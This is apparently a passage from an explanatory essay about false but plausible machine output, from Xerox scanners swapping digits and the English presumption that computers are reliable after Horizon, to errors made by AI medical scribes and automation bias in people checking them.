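*Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes a fault that Kriesel, a German technology researcher, found in July 2013. He had scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office machine that copies and scans. On the copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, while a much larger room next to it was labelled as only 14. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* gives the larger room's original figure as 21.11. In a table of costs, a 65 had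 become an 85, which somebody noticed only because such figures usually appear in ascending order. The false digits were sharp and in the right typeface. Kriesel had switched off text recognition, so the machine was only supposed to store a picture of the page.

The machine's image compression caused this. It cut each page into small patches, and when two patches looked alike, it stored one and printed it in both places. Suppose each digit takes up 12 by 20 pixels, and the software treats two patches as identical if fewer than 5% of their pixels differ. The stroke that turns a 6 into an 8 might cover ten pixels, or about 4% of the patch. The software could then discard the 6 and print a copy of an 8 from elsewhere on the page. A lossless version of the method also stores the ten pixels that differ, so it can restore the 6. Xerox's machines seem to have skipped that step.

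This counts as misreading, although it involved no language model or training data. A system can make plausible substitutions if it has a sharp replacement available and discards the evidence against it. Readers can usually recognize a bad photocopy because it is blurred, but these digits were sharp because they were real digits from another part of the page. Kriesel found that even perfectly readable characters could change.

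The manufacturer's assurances were unreliable too. Xerox's support staff did not know that the machines could swap characters, although the manuals mentioned it. The company then said that its factory settings were safe, but Kriesel reproduced the fault with the recommended compression at an even higher resolution. Xerox eventually confirmed an eight-year-old bug that affected every compression mode, and released patches that removed the pattern matching. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed the patches. The patches could not repair old scans, because the files no longer contained the original digits.

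### The legal presumption and Horizon

English criminal law has a formal version of this presumption. Courts traditionally presumed that mechanical instruments were working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*). In 1984 Parliament reversed this for computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, anyone who relied on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record.

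The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in data entry. Xerox's false digits were not obvious, and nobody had entered them by mistake. Parliament accepted the recommendation, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side must prove that it was working.

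The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches, using records from its accounting system, Horizon. The records showed shortfalls in their accounts that did not exist, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them on this evidence. Each defendant could in theory have rebutted the presumption that the computer was reliable, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to do so is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Unlike Kriesel, who could compare the copy with the original plan, sub-postmasters could not look inside Horizon.

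Under section 69, the Post Office would have had to show that Horizon was working properly. That might have exposed the faults earlier, but a prosecutor can sincerely vouch for a faulty system, just as Xerox's support staff would probably have vouched for their scanners.

### Where reform stands

Between January and April 2025, the government asked for evidence on the presumption. The justice minister Sarah Sackman warned that a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could devastate people's lives, Computer Weekly reported. The Ministry of Justice proposed that any reform cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. It would therefore cover evidence from accounting software but not text messages, digital photographs or breathalyser readings.

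AI transcription is hard to classify as either a record or generated text. A transcript appears to be a record of what somebody said or wrote, but a model generates every word of it. Even a scan can be more than a record. The output of Xerox's machines looked like a captured image, but some of the digits in it came from the software.

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law in early 2026. In a February debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one peer called the presumption "inaccurate, unsafe and far from future-proof". JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) describes a briefing in which the law reform charity supported requiring courts to consider the reliability of computer evidence before admitting it.

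In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a revised amendment, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that would have abolished the presumption. Courts could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. This would have spared them from examining every uncontested record, a concern because computer evidence is common in high-volume cases such as driving offences. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and said that those countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

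Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the government indicated it would address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Arbuthnot welcomed this but said it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament. Another peer asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without access to the system, according to Westminster Brief. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

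Court rules may be able to require earlier disclosure or give defendants a better chance to challenge software, but they may not be able to remove the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), record the committee's view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The minutes list no agenda item on computer evidence, but the presumption about computers is also part of the common law.

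In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) has proposed a rule for federal courts that takes the opposite position. If a party offered machine output without an expert witness, and the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony, the output would have to meet the standard for experts. That standard requires a reliable method, reliably applied to the facts of the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee reviewed the proposal again in May 2026 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

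### Working properly and still wrong

The English presumption concerns whether a computer was operating correctly, which is a reasonable question to ask about accounting software. Arithmetic determines the right balance, so software that reports a false shortfall has a fault in its code or data. Someone who finds the fault can explain the error and look for other accounts it affected.

A vision-language model can work as its developers intended and still print a name that is not on the page. An engineer who examined the system that prints "Clark" for a blank form would find nothing broken. Proof that a model was working properly is weak evidence that its output is accurate. Restoring section 69 would not solve this, because its test was also whether the computer was operating properly. Chakrabarti's amendment fits AI better because its test was whether the evidence was reliable.

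PROBabLE Futures (2025), a submission by academics who study AI in criminal justice, proposes treating probabilistic systems separately from rule-based devices. This division is useful, but probability is not the whole problem. A model that always picks the most likely token can give the same wrong output every time. The Xerox machines also show why repetition is a poor test. Repeating the scan of the plan could reveal the fault in one model, which made different substitutions each time, but not in another, which made the same ones on every scan.

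The Xerox fault also had a single cause that the company could remove, whereas a language model has no separate gap-filling component. Training can make it guess less often, but a court would still need to know whether it had guessed in the passage at issue. The best evidence for that is the original image or recording. If nobody has kept it, a defendant may be unable to rebut the transcript, even under fair rules.

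### How people respond to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. In 1999, psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with students who monitored a simulated flight. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

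Training in the use of AI does not reliably prevent people from being misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors with such training to diagnose six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the bad advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points. The trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because both groups had it.

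Neither experiment involved checking a transcription. In the trial that comes closer, in a children's emergency department, doctors caught most unsupported additions but few wrongly expanded abbreviations. People may find an error more easily when something else contradicts it. Kriesel's colleagues could see that one room was larger than another, and that 85 was out of order in a list. Readers have no such clue when a surname is wrong in an otherwise consistent letter.

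Better systems could also make checking less effective, because a clerk who has checked 500 correct pages may only glance at the next one. This is a reason to test how many errors remain after the clerk's review, instead of assuming that the review will catch them.

### Medical notes and the duty to check

AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft medical note, rely heavily on human review. In Australia, 40% of family doctors who responded to an online survey in November 2025 used them regularly, up from 22% in August 2024. *Off the Record*, a 2026 report by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, describes the systems as "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and argues that their adoption has outpaced regulation.

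The report includes errors that doctors described at a webinar run by Avant, an Australian medical insurer. One patient denied having chest pain, but the AI scribe recorded that they had it. Another note recorded a breast cancer on the wrong side. A letter omitted the word "not" and so stated that a patient had epilepsy. These are examples that doctors chose to share, so they do not show how often such errors occur. The report also cites the Financial Times, which found that about 90% of closely checked AI notes at Stanford's medical school needed manual corrections. That figure does not separate dangerous errors from minor ones or show how many a busy doctor would catch.

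*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes an error that reached a patient's record in 2026, as reported by Australia's ABC. The patient's urologist used an AI scribe with her consent. After surgery for kidney stones, she read the urologist's letter to her family doctor. It stated that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never done, and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a reference to illegal drugs could affect her case.

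The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She could not establish how the mushrooms had got into it, but thought the dictation or transcription process was probably to blame. The false detail was harder to spot because the letter used it to explain a real symptom. The patient caught it because she knew the facts and happened to see the letter, so sending notes to patients could help catch such errors. It would not help patients who cannot read the note or do not know which details matter.

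In Australia, doctors are responsible for reviewing and correcting their notes, including those drafted by AI scribes, so patients have someone to hold accountable. However, most scribe companies say they delete the audio once the system has transcribed it. This protects privacy, but it means the doctor has to check the note against memory. Keeping the audio until the doctor has approved the note would allow a better check, though it would protect privacy less.

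Under Australian guidance, an AI scribe that only writes notes, summaries or letters is not a medical device, according to newsGP's *Little oversight*, although users report that scribes often propose diagnoses or treatments too. The TGA, Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices, says a scribe that meets the definition of a device must be on the official register unless exempt. AusDoc's *Patients should have the right to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’* reports that the TGA has been reviewing how the definition applies to scribes.

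Britain has gone further, with the National Health Service in England requiring scribes to meet formal standards and register with the medical devices regulator, according to Pursuit's *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes*. But researchers in a study cited by Digital Rights Watch found explicit claims of registration in the lowest class of medical device for only nine of 118 products available to British clinicians, and could find only six of those on the register. Registration also doesn't show that a particular note is accurate, so NHS England advises health services to confirm that a product works for patients with different accents.

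### The case for trusting the output

Checking everything would remove much of the reason for using these systems. Gefen cites an American study of 263 clinicians in which reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. The clinicians also reported a lower mental workload and more attention to their patients. The study had no control group, so other causes may explain part of the fall in burnout.

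People make mistakes too. In 2016 Microsoft researchers found that professional transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on one set of recorded telephone calls and 11.3% on another. The company's speech recognition system did about as well. Doctors' notes also contain errors and omissions, but Digital Rights Watch concludes from several studies that AI scribes generally make more mistakes than doctors do. A fair comparison needs to test people and AI systems on the same recordings or pages, and should count serious errors separately.

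People can also trust some output more than the rest. Suppose an office has 10,000 form fields, most of them clean, and a clerk takes 30 seconds to check each one:

| Fields | Number | Wrong | Share right | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,500 | 19 | 99.8% | 79 hours |
| Damaged | 500 | 150 | 70% | 4 hours |
| All | 10,000 | 169 | 98.3% | 83 hours |

If the clerk checks only the damaged fields and catches every error there, each error takes less than two minutes to find. In the clean fields, each takes about four hours. It is therefore sensible to presume that the clean fields are right for a mailing list, but perhaps not for names in a police archive, where one mistake can hide a victim's record. The office also has to know which fields are hard for the system to read, and these may include text that is clear to a person.

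### Reliability on average and on one page

The system in this example is right 98.3% of the time on average, but only 70% of the time on damaged fields. For someone with a damaged form, the 70% figure is the better guide. A published accuracy score can be even less useful than the average, because it may come from cleaner documents or from a benchmark that models can partly pass without the images.

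The gap matters most when people dispute a record, because they are more likely to challenge wrong entries than right ones. Suppose they challenge all 169 wrong entries and 1% of the 9,831 right ones, or about 98. Of these 267 disputed entries, 63% are wrong, although the system is right 98.3% of the time overall. The share will be lower if people also have reasons to challenge accurate records, such as escaping a debt. If they challenge 10% of the right entries, about 15% of the disputed ones are wrong, which is still almost nine times the overall error rate.

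A system's overall accuracy is a reasonable starting point for judging a disputed entry, but the challenge and the condition of the original are also evidence. A court that presumes the entry is right because the system is usually right makes the same mistake as a reader who transcribes a smudged name as "Clark" because Clark is the most common name. A bank clerk who sees a smudge on the form can take it into account, but someone who sees only the finished transcription cannot, unless the system has marked the smudge or the office has kept the form.
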